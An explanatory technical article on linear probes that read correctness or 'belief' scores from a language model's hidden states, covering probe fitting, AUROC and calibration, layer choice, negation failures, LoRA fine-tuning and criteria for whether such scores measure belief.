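# Linear probes for a language model's internal confidence, and whether fine-tuning makes its internal beliefs more accurate

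## Linear probes, belief scores and fine-tuning: the basic terms

A linear probe is a simple classifier trained on a neural network's internal activity to find out what information that activity contains. After a language model answers a question, a probe can score how strongly the model seems to treat its answer as correct. Researchers use these scores to detect false statements, to predict when a model will take an answer back, and to study whether further training changes what a model internally treats as true or only how it talks.

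Yang and Jia (2025), in *When Do LLMs Admit Their Mistakes?*, give an example that shows why such a number would be useful. A user asks a model to name a politician born in New York City, and the model wrongly answers "Hillary Clinton". When the user asks in a separate conversation where Hillary Clinton was born, the same model correctly answers Chicago. So the model in some sense has the fact that contradicts its first answer. Its internal state may or may not have marked that answer as wrong when the model gave it. The answer's text is the same in either case, so researchers look at the internal state.

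### Hidden states

A language model works on tokens, which are words or pieces of words. Each token enters the model as a vector, a list of numbers, and passes through a stack of layers. Each layer adds to the vector, drawing partly on the vectors of earlier tokens. A token's vector after a given layer is called a hidden state. Llama3.1-8B-Instruct, one of the models that Yang and Jia studied, has 32 layers and hidden states of 4,096 numbers each, so the last token of "Hillary Clinton" produces 32 hidden states, or about 131,000 numbers. The model uses the last of these hidden states to compute a probability for every possible next token. The others are intermediate results, with no labels for what their numbers represent.

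Information flows only from earlier tokens to later ones. The hidden state at "Hillary" therefore cannot reflect the "Clinton" that follows, and a probe that judges a whole answer must take its input from the end of the answer or later. An experiment in *The Geometry of Truth* (Marks and Tegmark, 2023) supports using these positions. Marks and Tegmark gave LLaMA-2-13B the false statement that Chicago is in Canada and asked for a verdict, TRUE or FALSE. They then copied in hidden states, one at a time, from a run on the true statement about Toronto and checked whether the verdict shifted. The states that shifted it were in three places: at the city name, at the last word of the statement and the punctuation after it, and at the very end of the prompt, where the model was about to give its verdict. Marks and Tegmark interpreted the second group as holding a summary of whether the statement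 was true.

### From a hidden state to a score

The usual probe is a logistic regression. Write h for the hidden state. The probe has one weight for each coordinate of h, collected in a vector w, and a constant b, and it computes

p = σ(w·h + b), where σ(z) = 1 / (1 + e^(−z)).

The product w·h is the sum of the coordinates, each multiplied by its weight, and σ maps the sum to a value between 0 and 1. A sum of 0 gives 0.5, a sum of 2 gives 0.88 and a sum of −2 gives 0.12. To fit the probe, a researcher collects answers that are known to be right or wrong, runs the model over each one and saves the hidden state. A fitting procedure then adjusts w and b, which together contain 4,097 numbers for Llama3.1-8B, until p is high for the correct answers and low for the wrong ones. The language model itself does not change. The value of p for a new answer is its belief score.

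The labels in this procedure record what is true, not what the model believes. Calling the probe's output a "belief" score assumes that the hidden state can contain only what the model has worked out, so when the model is mistaken, the score should reflect the mistake. This is plausible if the model gets most of the training examples right. If it does not, the training labels often differ from what the model believes, and it is unclear what the probe has learned. Marks and Tegmark restricted their datasets to statements that their models very probably understood, such as "Sixty-one is larger than seventy-four".

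Another recipe needs no fitting. Average the hidden states of the correct answers, average those of the wrong ones, and subtract:

v = μ⁺ − μ⁻.

This is the difference-in-means direction, and the product v·h serves as a score. The direction v can be quite different from w. In an invented example, a model's hidden states have two coordinates, h = (t + f, f), where t is +1 for true answers and −1 for wrong ones, and f is an unrelated feature, such as the topic, that varies between −3 and 3. Truth shifts only the first coordinate, so the model's truth direction is (1, 0), which is the direction the difference in means gives. A classifier does better with the weights (1, −1), which separate the answers perfectly because the first coordinate minus the second equals t, whatever the topic. Logistic regression moves toward those weights, but a step along (1, −1) changes the topic as well as the truth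 value.

Marks and Tegmark describe this geometry in general terms. They prove that, with unlimited data and the same spread in both classes, logistic regression finds the direction given by multiplying v by the inverse of the covariance matrix (the table of how the coordinates vary together). A probe's accuracy therefore does not show which direction the model uses.

### Ranking and calibration

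Most studies of belief scores report AUROC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve. AUROC is the chance that a randomly chosen correct answer has a higher score than a randomly chosen wrong one. Guessing gives 0.5 and a perfect ranking gives 1.0.

Suppose a probe gives three correct answers the scores 0.9, 0.7 and 0.4, and three wrong answers the scores 0.8, 0.3 and 0.2. Matching each correct answer with each wrong one gives nine pairs. The 0.9 is higher than all three wrong answers' scores, while the 0.7 and the 0.4 are each higher than two. The correct answer therefore scores higher in seven of the nine pairs, which gives an AUROC of about 0.78.

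Halving every score leaves the order the same, so AUROC is still 0.78. But every score is now below 0.5, so a user who accepted only answers above that threshold would reject all six. The average score has fallen from 0.55 to 0.275, while half of the answers are still correct. The scores are no longer calibrated. Calibration is the agreement between confidence and how often answers are correct, so about 80% of the answers that score 0.8 should be right. The Brier score, which is the mean squared gap between the score and the outcome (1 for correct, 0 for wrong), reflects this loss. It rises from 0.205 to 0.26, and lower is better. Giving every answer a score of 0.5 would result in a Brier score of 0.25.

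Yang and Jia measure their belief scores by AUROC, so "more accurate beliefs" in their study means that the scores better rank right answers above wrong ones. It does not mean that an answer with a score of 0.8 has an 80% chance of being right. AUROC also compares answers to different questions, so a probe that only distinguished easy questions from hard ones could do fairly well without detecting anything about the particular answer.

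### Five things that can come apart

In the Clinton case, public record shows that the answer is wrong, whatever any model computes. Stored knowledge is what the model shows when asked about a fact directly, and here it correctly places Clinton's birth in Chicago. Internal belief is the model's own assessment of "Hillary Clinton" as an answer at the moment it gives that answer. Yang and Jia chose the term to distinguish this assessment from actual correctness. Internal belief can also differ from stored knowledge, because recalling a birthplace when asked for it is a different task from checking a name just produced against a condition in the question.

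Uncertainty is a separate property, which concerns how much the model's answers vary when it is asked the same question repeatedly. If five attempts at the question produce five different politicians, the model is uncertain, and if all five produce Clinton, it is not. Neither result shows whether the model treats Clinton as a wrong answer. Yang and Jia interpret a low belief score, on a scale from 0 to 1, as a sign that the model treats the answer as incorrect, although it can be mistaken for a sign of uncertainty.

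Stated confidence is the certainty a model expresses in words or numbers when asked. It is the only one of the five that a user sees directly as a claim about certainty. Developers can train it directly, like any other output, so a model might learn to write "I am 60% sure" without changing how it assesses the answer.

### Supervised fine-tuning and LoRA

Supervised fine-tuning continues a model's training on examples that pair an input with a desired output. For each example, it raises the probability that the model assigns to every token of the desired output, given the input and the tokens before it. The training objective has no term for hidden states or beliefs. If these change, it is because the change helps the model produce the desired outputs.

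In full fine-tuning every weight in the model may move. Many studies, Yang and Jia's among them, use a cheaper method, low-rank adaptation or LoRA, which Hu, Shen and colleagues (2021), in *LoRA*, introduced. A layer multiplies its input x by large weight matrices. LoRA freezes such a matrix, W₀, and adds a correction that is the product of two thin matrices, B and A:

output = W₀x + BAx.

Training adjusts only A and B. Since B starts at zero, the adapted model is at first identical to the original. *Bayesian Low-rank Adaptation for Large Language Models* (2023) uses 4,096 as a typical matrix dimension and 8 as the rank, the narrow side of A and B. A square matrix of that size has about 16.8 million entries, while A and B together have 8 × (4,096 + 4,096) = 65,536, or 0.4% as many. Hu and colleagues found that a rank of one or two could be enough for GPT-3, which has 175 billion parameters.

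A small adapter can have a large effect on a probe's output. The adapter adds its correction at many layers, and each layer builds on the output of earlier ones, so the hidden state at the end of an answer may shift considerably. If it shifts along w, the belief score changes. Researchers can't tell from the score alone whether the model now assesses the answer differently or encodes the same assessment in a different way, so it matters whether they keep the old probe or fit a new one.

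### Early history, 2016 to 2023

Linear probes are older than large language models. Alain and Bengio (2016) proposed them in *Understanding intermediate layers using linear classifier probes* as a way to study the layers of a neural network one at a time. In their networks, linear classifiers separated the classes better at deeper layers.

In *Language Models (Mostly) Know What They Know*, Kadavath, Conerly and colleagues (2022) measured two kinds of confidence in Anthropic models of up to 52 billion parameters. P(True) is the probability that a particular answer is correct, which they obtained by showing the model its own answer and asking whether it was true or false. P(IK), for "I know", is the probability that the model will answer a question correctly, estimated before it proposes an answer. To train P(IK), they sampled 30 answers to each trivia question and trained an added output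 head to predict the share that were correct. This worked well on trivia, with an AUROC of 0.864, and P(IK) also responded sensibly to context. For example, adding the relevant Wikipedia article to the prompt raised P(IK) from 18% to 78% for an obscure question about a rodeo hall of fame.

The same classifier ranked even better on arithmetic, which it had not seen in training, at 0.928. But its Brier score was worse than on trivia (0.194 against 0.151), an example of good ranking with poor calibration. Later writers sometimes call P(IK) a probe, which is slightly misleading because Kadavath and colleagues fine-tuned the entire model along with the head. Their result shows that a model can learn to predict its own success, but it is harder to say how much of that information the model contained before the training.

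In *The Internal State of an LLM Knows When It's Lying*, Azaria and Mitchell (2023) trained a classifier on a language model's hidden states without changing the model itself. They wrote about 6,000 true and false sentences on six topics, trained the classifier on five topics and tested it on the sixth. At the best layer, its average accuracy was 71% for OPT-6.7b and 83% for LLaMA-2-7b. Asking OPT directly, with a few worked examples in the prompt, was only slightly more accurate than guessing. On sentences that OPT had generated, the classifier was only about 60% accurate with the usual cut-off of 0.5, partly because it scored most of them as true. Raising the cut-off increased accuracy to about 70% at the better layers.

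Their classifier was a small neural network with three hidden layers, not a linear probe. *Truth is Universal* (2024) recounts that Levinstein and Herrmann showed that the classifier, trained only on affirmative sentences, failed on negated ones. It had therefore probably learned something other than truth.

Marks and Tegmark addressed that objection with strictly linear probes. In the larger LLaMA-2 models, probes trained only on comparisons of numbers classified Spanish–English translations as true or false with over 95% accuracy. To rule out that the probes were merely detecting likely text, Marks and Tegmark used negated sentences such as "The city of Paris is not in", where the most probable next country, France, makes the sentence false. They also shifted hidden states along the probe directions to test whether the model's true-or-false judgments changed accordingly. When the directions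 came from a dataset about cities, the logistic probe's closed 13% of the gap between false and true statements in the 13-billion-parameter model, and the difference-in-means direction closed 77%. In the 70-billion-parameter model, they closed 55% and 58% respectively.

Azaria and Mitchell guessed that a language model develops such a direction because it helps predict the next sentence, since a text that has just claimed the sun orbits the Earth is likely to continue differently from one that has it right. *Emergence of Linear Truth Encodings in Language Models* (Ravfogel, Yehudai and colleagues, 2025) shows this happening in a one-layer model. When true statements tend to appear alongside other true ones and false alongside false, the model first memorises individual facts and only much later separates true from false along a line, which improves its predictions. This is one possible explanation,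 and a direction learned this way would track the kind of text a claim belongs to, which is closely related to whether the claim is true but not the same.

Marks and Tegmark acknowledge that they could not distinguish truth from what is commonly believed, because all their statements were simple and uncontroversial. They also excluded question answering because, under their definition, "What country is Paris in? France" has no truth value. Their tests therefore don't cover belief scores for answers like "Hillary Clinton".

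This raises the questions of what the score measures and how fine-tuning affects it. The score could measure the truth of an answer, the model's own assessment of that truth, or something that usually accompanies these, such as how familiar the answer is. Yang and Jia claim that fine-tuning made their models' internal beliefs more accurate, rather than merely teaching them a new way of answering. A rise in AUROC can support that claim only if the score measures belief both before and after fine-tuning.

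## How a probe is trained and read layer by layer

Researchers don't know in advance which layer holds the clearest information about an answer, so they usually fit a separate probe at each one. They collect labelled answers, choose a token, save its hidden state at every layer, fit the probes and test them on held-out answers. They then plot the probes' AUROC against layer depth, which gives a curve called a layer profile. How to interpret the curve depends on several choices made in this process.

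### Fitting the probes

Studies differ in where they get the labelled answers. Marks and Tegmark used simple true and false statements. *The Confidence Manifold* (Cho, Wu and colleagues, 2026) showed the model right and wrong answers to each of the 817 questions in TruthfulQA, which invite common misconceptions. Since every question appears with both labels, a probe can't do well merely by telling easy questions from hard ones. But the model only reads these answers and might never have given them itself. Other researchers grade the model's own answers. The model mostly gets easy questions right and hard ones wrong, however, so a probe can use a question's difficulty to predict the label. *LUMOS* (2026) combines the approaches by pairing each correct answer with a wrong one from the model's own output, where there is one.

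The choice of token depends on the probe's purpose. A probe that predicts success, rather than judging a finished answer, reads the last token of the prompt, before the model has written anything. The wording of the prompt also affects which direction a probe finds. In *Testing the Limits of Truth Directions in LLMs*, Poulis, Crovella and Terzi (2026) compared probes on a bare statement, such as "The city of Paris is in France.", with probes on the same statement placed between "Is the following correct?" and "Answer:". In Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, the truth directions from the two prompts were almost at right angles for simple factual statements. When Poulis and colleagues kept the question but dropped "Answer:", the directions were again close to those for the bare statement, so the cue to respond apparently caused much of the difference. A comparison of a model before and after fine-tuning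 therefore needs to use the same prompt both times.

*Geometry of Confabulation and Refusal in Small Language Models* (2026) describes a typical fitting procedure. Each question yields 29 hidden states of 2,048 numbers, one for the input and one for each of 28 layers. At each layer, the procedure rescales every coordinate to the same spread, compresses the 2,048 coordinates to the 16 directions in which the states vary most, and fits a logistic regression. It divides the questions into five folds, fits on four and tests on the fifth, and repeats this until each fold has served as the test. The rescaling and compression use only the four training folds, so that information about the test answers doesn't leak into the probe.

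Probes have so many weights that they must be tested on answers they weren't trained on. For their simplest task, Poulis and colleagues fitted 4,096 weights to 1,116 statements. With more weights than examples, a probe can usually fit its training labels perfectly even if the labels are random. For the same reason, related examples should stay in the same fold. *Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers* (2026) splits its data by question because hidden states from one chain of reasoning are so similar that a probe could otherwise succeed by matching them to a chain in its training data.

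### What the shape of the curve can mean

A rising curve means that correctness becomes easier to read with a weighted sum. How deep in the model this happens depends on the task. In Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, Poulis and colleagues found that probes on simple statements about cities were almost perfect from the early or middle layers, while probes on arithmetic improved much later. At layer 12 of 32, a probe on single sums such as "37 + 15 = 52" still had an AUROC of about 0.65. This is consistent with the model being able to retrieve a fact early but needing more layers to work out a sum.

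After the rise, the curve often flattens. Each layer adds to the vector it receives, so whatever an earlier layer added stays there unless a later one cancels it. A high AUROC at layer 30 therefore doesn't show that the model assesses the answer at layer 30. Suppose layer 12 adds a fixed amount along one direction whenever an answer is correct, and no later layer changes the vector along that direction. Probes at every layer from 12 onward could then detect this signal, although only layer 12 produced it.

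Two findings fit this explanation. In *How Do Linear Probes Emerge?*, Palit, Draye and colleagues (2026) traced which internal features contribute to a probe's score in Gemma-2-2B and found a shared core that becomes active early and persists through the network. Cho and colleagues compared the weights of probes at different layers. In the last 30% of a model's depth, the average similarity was 0.81, where 1 means the same direction. A layer profile can't rule out that later layers also strengthen the signal. To find where the model computes the signal, researchers have to change hidden states at particular layers, as Marks and Tegmark did.

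Palit and colleagues call the layer where a probe's average score rises most steeply the "belief point". For truthfulness in Gemma-2-2B, this is layer 14. The measurement doesn't fully support the name, because they average only over positive examples, and that score could rise without the probe separating true from false any better.

In some models, probe performance falls again near the last layers. These layers prepare the next token, and at the end of an answer that token may have little to do with whether the answer was right. In Mistral-7B, Cho and colleagues found the best probe at layer 23 of 32. The hidden states varied along about 25 dimensions at layer 25 and more than 80 at layers 30 to 32, an increase they attribute to preparation for output. A probe needs more examples to find the same signal among so much unrelated variation, so a late fall doesn't show that the model has lost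 the information.

### Reversal on negated statements

A layer where a probe has a nearly perfect AUROC can still be a bad choice, because the probe may fail on statements worded differently. Poulis and colleagues trained probes on affirmative statements like "The city of Paris is in France" and tested them on negated ones like "The city of Paris is not in Australia". In Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, the probes were nearly perfect on affirmative statements from layer 4. But at layers 4 to 10, their AUROC on negated statements was close to 0, far below the 0.5 expected from guessing, which means they almost always scored false statements as more likely to be true than true ones. This reversal disappeared in the middle layers.

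A probe that detects only whether a city and country belong together, as Paris and France do, gets every affirmative statement right and every negated one wrong. Let m be +1 if the pair belongs together and −1 if it doesn't, and let s be +1 for an affirmative statement and −1 for a negated one. The statement's truth is the product m × s, which equals m for affirmative statements and −m for negated ones. A linear probe can recover truth across both kinds of statement only if the model has already combined m and s, because no weighted sum of the two separates positive products from negative ones.

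Poulis and colleagues measured how much of the truth-related variation in the hidden states two directions explained as the layers progressed. At layer 7, a direction that reverses under negation explained about 38%, and a general direction that works for both affirmative and negated statements explained about 10%. At layer 12, each explained about 33%. By layer 16, the general direction explained more than the reversing one, whose share was falling.

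This confirms the failure that Levinstein and Herrmann found in Azaria and Mitchell's classifier, and suggests that the failure depends on depth. It also changes how to interpret *Truth is Universal*, in which Bürger, Hamprecht and Nadler explained the failure by describing truth as a two-dimensional structure made up of these same two directions. According to Poulis and colleagues, the model is only halfway through a transition at layer 12, the layer that paper analysed, and the two-dimensional structure is not a general property of how models represent truth.

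Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct is also one of the models Yang and Jia studied. An early-layer score for the answer "Hillary Clinton" to a question asking for a politician born in New York City might mostly reflect how strongly the model associates the name with the place. Testing the probe on more answers of the same kind wouldn't reveal this, because the strongly associated answers would usually be the true ones there too.

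Probes on middle layers also have limits. On statements claiming that exactly two of five listed cities were in Germany, a probe trained on such statements reached an accuracy of 0.82, while one trained on the two-city version of the task reached only 0.57. Accuracy had already dropped with three cities, which suggests that counting was the difficulty, although longer statements could also explain the drop.

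### Probes that read only the question

Some probes predict whether a model will answer correctly before it starts answering. In *No Answer Needed*, Moreno Cencerrado, Gonzalvez Hawthorne and colleagues (2025) tested such a probe on six models of 7 to 70 billion parameters. They saved the hidden state at the last token of each question, let the model answer, and graded the answer. The probe was the difference between the model's mean hidden state on questions it got right and on those it got wrong. They trained it on TriviaQA, a large set of trivia questions, and applied the same direction to five other datasets.

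| Test questions | Example | AUROC across the six models |
|---|---|---|
| TriviaQA | What is the collective name of the four holy books of the Hindu religion? | 0.734–0.826 |
| Cities | In which country is the city of Hungerford located? | 0.732–0.880 |
| Notable people | What year was Thabo Mbeki born? | 0.680–0.825 |
| Olympic medals | Which country won gold in a given event in 1948? | 0.586–0.770 |
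| Simple arithmetic | What is 5 plus 2? | 0.782–0.858 |
| GSM8K | Word problems that need several steps | 0.499–0.601 |

The probe transferred well to most factual questions and to simple sums, but on GSM8K it was little better than guessing. Training it on about 2,560 trivia questions worked as well as training it on the full set of 48,540, and its GSM8K score stayed near chance however many were used. Moreno Cencerrado and colleagues suggest that recalling facts and reasoning through a problem rely on different internal mechanisms.

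The hidden states contained some information about success on GSM8K. A classifier trained on GSM8K was 65 to 67% accurate, compared with about 50% for the one trained on trivia. So the trivia classifier failed on GSM8K at least partly because its direction didn't transfer. Hidden states can also contain information about success on coding tasks. In *Code Correctness Is Linearly Decodable from LLM Hidden States Before Generation* (2026), a probe trained on such tasks predicted from the prompt alone whether the model's first attempt would pass the tests, with an AUROC of 0.881.

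It is harder to tell how much of this comes from the model's assessment of its own ability, because the text of a question already reveals a lot. In the coding study, prompt length alone gave an AUROC of 0.657. Moreno Cencerrado and colleagues also trained a classifier on question embeddings from a separate OpenAI model, which contain no information about the state of the model being tested. This classifier beat the probe for five of the six models on TriviaQA. The probe did better for all six on the Cities questions, which is the stronger evidence that hidden states add information beyond the question text.

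*Operational Proto-Introspection in Looped Language Models* (2026) reports a similar problem with a probe that read a model's hidden states slightly later, 48 tokens into its reasoning and before it had stated an answer. The probe predicted correctness with an AUROC of 0.758, but surface features of the text did about as well at distinguishing one question from another. Some signal remained when the comparison was between two answers to the same question, where difficulty is constant.

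Moreno Cencerrado and colleagues interpret their direction as a measure of confidence, partly because questions that a model answered with "I don't know" had especially low scores. Among the birth-year questions that Mistral 7B answered correctly, those about Charles Darwin and Albert Einstein scored highest, which would also fit a measure of how familiar the person is. Because the score depends only on the question, it is the same whatever answer follows. It can show whether the model tends to get the question wrong, but not whether the model treats "Hillary Clinton" as a wrong answer.

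### One direction or several

Cho and colleagues investigated how much of the hidden state a correctness probe needs. Across 11 models, from the 124-million-parameter GPT-2 to Qwen2.5-14B, probes on each model's best layer had AUROCs of 0.80 to 0.97 on TruthfulQA. They then reduced the hidden states to the directions that varied most closely with the labels. For every model, the probe did best with two to eight directions. GPT-2's AUROC was 0.76 with three directions and 0.62 with 32.

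Within this small space, the "confidence manifold" of the paper's title, a simple rule worked as well as a trained classifier. The rule compares an answer's distance from the average correct answer with its distance from the average wrong one. Twenty-five labelled answers were enough to reach 0.69 on GPT-2. Even in the full hidden state, the difference in means scored between 0.72 and 0.91 across nine models.

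The reduced versions probably declined beyond eight directions because they overfitted. An ordinary probe that penalises large weights scored 0.80 on GPT-2 using all 768 coordinates, so the extra coordinates aren't harmful in themselves.

For a more direct test, Cho and colleagues swapped a few directions between right and wrong answers in five models and checked whether the predicted correctness flipped. The effect was strongest with one to five directions. They also added the probe's direction to the hidden states of Qwen2-7B while it answered questions. The error rate was 61% with the strongest push toward "wrong" and 52% with the strongest push toward "correct", while random directions changed it by less than one point. They graded these answers by word overlap with reference answers, which is a rough measure.

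The direction also depended heavily on the dataset. Probes trained on TruthfulQA averaged between 0.39 and 0.66 on three other question sets. On a fourth, HaluEval, they scored between 0.18 and 0.47, mostly well below chance, as with the negated statements. Probes trained on HaluEval reached about 0.99 there, and their direction was almost perpendicular to the TruthfulQA direction.

Cohen, Fahn and de Melo (2025), in *Pretrained LLMs Learn Multiple Types of Uncertainty*, found the same pattern across 16 datasets. They use "uncertainty" to mean a predicted chance of being wrong, not how much repeated answers vary. For each dataset and layer, they trained a probe on questions to predict whether the model would answer correctly. In Llama-3.1-8B, probe accuracy at the best layer ranged from 58% to 76%. The probe directions for different datasets were mostly close to perpendicular, and most probes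 performed near chance on other datasets. The main exceptions were between datasets in the same subject area. In Qwen2.5-7B, for example, probes trained on any one of three mathematics datasets also worked on the other two. Cohen and colleagues conclude that models have several distinct kinds of uncertainty.

The angles alone are poor evidence for that. In a space of 4,096 dimensions, two random directions are almost always nearly perpendicular, and two noisy estimates of the same direction can also be far apart. The failure to transfer is stronger evidence, but it could also arise if each probe had learned cues specific to its own dataset. Moreno Cencerrado and colleagues also found mostly unrelated directions when they trained on small datasets, and they favour this explanation for some of those directions. Their TriviaQA direction transferred best, probably because trivia covers so many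 topics.

More varied training data helped in Cho and colleagues' experiments too. When they trained on several datasets and tested on one they had left out, Qwen2-7B's average rose from 0.66 to 0.91, while GPT-2's stayed at 0.50. The newer models, at least, seem to have some signal shared across datasets that training on a single dataset doesn't isolate.

### Choosing a layer

Reporting only the highest result from 32 probes makes the probe look better than it is. Suppose the true AUROC is 0.70 at every layer, and the test set is small enough that each measurement is typically off by 0.02. If the errors were independent, the highest of the 32 results would average about 0.74. But neighbouring layers have similar hidden states and so similar errors, which makes the inflation smaller. Cohen and colleagues report accuracy for the best layer of each model on each dataset. These accuracies would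 be somewhat too high if they chose the layers using the test questions.

One remedy is to choose the layer on separate data. *LUMOS* uses a development set, but it reports the average score of correct answers, which would also rise if the probe scored every answer higher. Moreno Cencerrado and colleagues used a separate set of 10,000 trivia questions only to choose the layer. As a check, Cho and colleagues repeated the selection inside each training fold, and their AUROC changed by only 0.005 for Qwen2-7B and 0.026 for GPT-2-Large.

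Choosing the layer on separate data prevents an inflated score, but the chosen layer may still be a poor one for another task. For Llama 3.3 70B, the best layer on trivia questions was layer 76 of 80, where the probe scored 0.835 on simple arithmetic and 0.499 on GSM8K. Layer 32 was the best for both of those tasks, with scores of 0.979 and 0.625. The fact that the same layer was best on both suggests the difference is real. For Ministral 8B, the best layer on GSM8K was layer 2 of 36, which is so early in the network that the probe was probably picking up the wording of the problem.

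Another remedy is to choose the layer by a rule fixed in advance. Bürger and colleagues chose the layer where the gap between true and false statements was largest relative to the spread within each group. This leaves less room to pick a layer for its high score, but Poulis and colleagues found that the ratio peaks at different layers for different tasks, so the rule doesn't identify one best layer for a model. They reported results for every layer instead, so readers can see whether a high score extends across many neighboring layers or is isolated.

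Comparing probes at a single layer before and after fine-tuning can create an apparent improvement. Suppose fine-tuning makes the same information readable starting at layer 14 instead of layer 20. AUROC at layer 16 then rises, even if the best layer of the fine-tuned model is no better than the best layer of the original. Measuring AUROC at every layer of both models would reveal this shift.

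## What a probe score must pass to count as a measure of belief

A high AUROC at a well-chosen layer shows that the hidden states contain information that correlates with correctness. It may be the model's own assessment of the answer, or another property that happens to separate right answers from wrong ones in the data. *Still No Lie Detector for Language Models* (Levinstein and Herrmann, 2023) argues that the usual way of building a probe makes these two possibilities very hard to tell apart.

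### Properties that accompany truth

To train a probe, researchers need statements that the model could know and that nobody seriously disputes. They can't use "France is hexagonal" or "We are morally responsible for our choices", because these have no agreed label. The true statements that remain are mostly commonly believed, easy to verify online and socially acceptable to assert. A probe that detected "true and commonly believed" would therefore do as well as one that detected truth, both on the training data and on any test data chosen in the same way.

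Levinstein and Herrmann compare this to an image classifier that has only seen cows on grass and camels on sand, and so may label a cow on sand as a camel. More varied photographs would solve that problem, but more varied statements help probes less, because researchers can't label many of the statements that would separate truth from general acceptance. Varied statements can still rule out some other explanations of what a probe tracks. For example, a probe that tracked popular belief would fail on the misconceptions in TruthfulQA. Negated statements are another such test. After Levinstein and Herrmann added negated statements about companies to the training data, their probes on LLaMA 30B were still only 53% to 60% accurate on negated scientific facts.

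Labelling errors make the problem worse. If some labels repeat a textbook's mistakes, a probe that tracks textbook claims will score higher than one that tracks truth.

Even an accurate probe might not measure what the model believes. Levinstein and Herrmann imagine someone who forecasts share prices by asking an uncle who is always wrong and then reversing his predictions. The forecasts are good and depend entirely on the uncle's advice, but the uncle doesn't believe them or act on them when he buys shares. A probe could be accurate in the same way. Suppose a model often wrongly names famous people when a question has two conditions. A probe trained on the model's graded answers could learn to give a low score to any famous name after such a question. It would correctly mark "Hillary Clinton" as wrong even if the model did not represent that answer as wrong.

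Since labels cause much of the trouble, one response is to do without them. Contrast-consistent search, which Burns and colleagues proposed in 2022, trains a probe on pairs made up of a statement and its negation. If p⁺ and p⁻ are the probe's scores for the two, training minimises

(1 − p⁺ − p⁻)² + min(p⁺, p⁻)².

The first term pushes the two scores to sum to 1, and the second prevents the probe from giving 0.5 to everything. Burns and colleagues reported accuracies that were often above 80%. When Levinstein and Herrmann applied the method to simple sentences in LLaMA 30B, however, the probes met the training objective almost perfectly but were only 50% to 57% accurate. The probe at the last layer had learned to detect negation. Its average score was 0.97 for affirmative sentences and 0.04 for negated ones, although only about half of each were true.

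Even a better version of this search might not be enough, because properties other than truth can satisfy the consistency condition. For any property P, the probability that a statement is true and has P, plus the probability that it is false or lacks P, equals 1. So "true and commonly believed" satisfies the condition as well as "true" does.

### The four criteria

The same two philosophers, Herrmann and Levinstein (2024), later proposed four criteria for judging whether a probe has found an internal representation of truth in *Standards for Belief Representations in LLMs*: accuracy, coherence, uniformity and use. They define such a representation as a mechanism that marks a sentence as true or false and that the model then uses to work out its output. A representation can meet each criterion to a greater or lesser degree.

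Accuracy means that the scores are mostly right on questions where the model should have true beliefs. Herrmann and Levinstein borrow the idea from the philosophy of interpretation. Someone interpreting an unknown language starts by assuming that its speakers are right about simple matters, such as whether it is raining, but doesn't assume the same about monetary policy. The probes that Marks and Tegmark trained on simple statements pass this test in the larger LLaMA-2 models. A probe fails it if it scores true negated statements as false and false ones as true.

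This criterion makes it harder to show that a model's beliefs have improved. When a probe does badly on a set of answers, either the model has false beliefs about them or the probe isn't measuring its beliefs. Researchers can tell which is true only by first showing that the probe is accurate on easy questions and then applying it to hard ones.

Coherence means that the scores for related statements are consistent with each other. A probe that gives "Paris is in France" 0.95 should give "Paris is not in France" about 0.05, and it fails if it gives 0.60. Rephrasing a statement should not change its score, so "the cup is to the right of the dog" should score the same as "the dog is to the left of the cup". The method should also work on combinations such as "Paris is in France and Proust was a French author". In the Clinton example, a probe might give a high score to "Hillary Clinton" as the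 answer to the New York question and a low score to "Hillary Clinton was born in New York City". It would then be unclear which score represented the model's belief.

A model can be coherent without being informative. *JevBench* (2026), a benchmark that tests whether models' probabilities are consistent, includes a reference model that ignores its input and gives every possible answer the same probability. This model scores 89.4 for coherence but is no more accurate than chance. Testing statements in pairs can also miss incoherence, as *Toward a Graded Measure of Belief Stability in Large Language Models* (2026) acknowledges about its own tests. Suppose a model gives each of three statements a probability of 0.5 and is certain, for every pair, that exactly one of the two is true. Each pair is coherent by itself, but the three judgments can't all be correct, because at least two of the statements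 must have the same truth value.

Uniformity means that the same representation works across subjects. Marks and Tegmark's probe meets this requirement when it transfers from comparisons of numbers to Spanish–English translations. The truth directions that Cho and colleagues found for TruthfulQA and HaluEval fail it because they are nearly perpendicular. Two subjects would also fail if their truth directions lay along the same line but pointed opposite ways. Herrmann and Levinstein treat uniformity as a practical requirement. A model that represented truth differently for each subject might still track it in some sense, but researchers couldn't read its beliefs on a subject they hadn't trained a probe for. Large models may meet the requirement more easily. A commenter on the forum post *How well do truth probes generalise* reported that truth probes seemed to transfer better in larger LLaMA-2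 models.

Use means that the representation helps determine the model's output in the way a belief would. In Herrmann and Levinstein's example, a model has to recommend an umbrella, a newspaper or an apple for a walk in the rain. If researchers push its representation of "umbrellas help keep people dry" towards false and the model then recommends the newspaper, that is evidence of use. Marks and Tegmark ran a real test of this kind by shifting a model's hidden states.

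A probe can read information from a layer where the model doesn't use it. *Extracting Algorithms in Pre-trained LLMs* (2026) gives an example using sequences from a hidden Markov model rather than facts. A hidden Markov model produces symbols according to a state that an observer can't see, so the observer can at best keep a probability for each possible state. Linear probes could recover these probabilities from a language model's earliest layers, but replacing the language model's whole hidden state there didn't change its predictions as expected. In OLMo-2-1B, such interventions failed entirely.

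Testing whether a model uses a representation is harder for truth than for grammar. If researchers change a model's representation of "People" from plural to singular, the next word should change from "are" to "is". Changing a belief has no single expected effect on what the model writes, because a model trained to mislead would benefit from accurate beliefs as much as one trained to inform, but would write something quite different.

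### Controls for rival explanations

The criteria leave researchers with the practical task of ruling out particular rivals. Each needs its own control.

| What the score might track | Control | Result that would expose it |
|---|---|---|
| Chance patterns in a small dataset | Shuffle the labels and refit the probe | The probe does about as well as before |
| Common phrasing | Train a classifier on the text alone | The classifier matches the probe |
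| Likelihood of the text | Include statements whose likelier wording is false | The score follows the likelier wording |
| Topic | Hold out whole topics, or compare answers to the same question | AUROC falls towards 0.5 |
| Agreement with the prompt | Put a false claim or a persona in the prompt | The score follows the claim or persona |

*Falsehood and Impossibility Are Different Directions in an AI's Representation of Language* (2026) used the first two of these controls for a related distinction, between coherent statements and incoherent ones such as paradoxes. Classifiers given only the number of tokens, the words or short strings of characters had balanced accuracies between 0.49 and 0.54, where guessing gives 0.50. The study also shuffled the labels 1,999 times within groups of five related examples. No shuffled version did as well as the real labels, which gave a p-value of 0.0005,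 the lowest possible with that many shuffles. Correcting for training a classifier at each of 35 depths raised the p-value to 0.0175.

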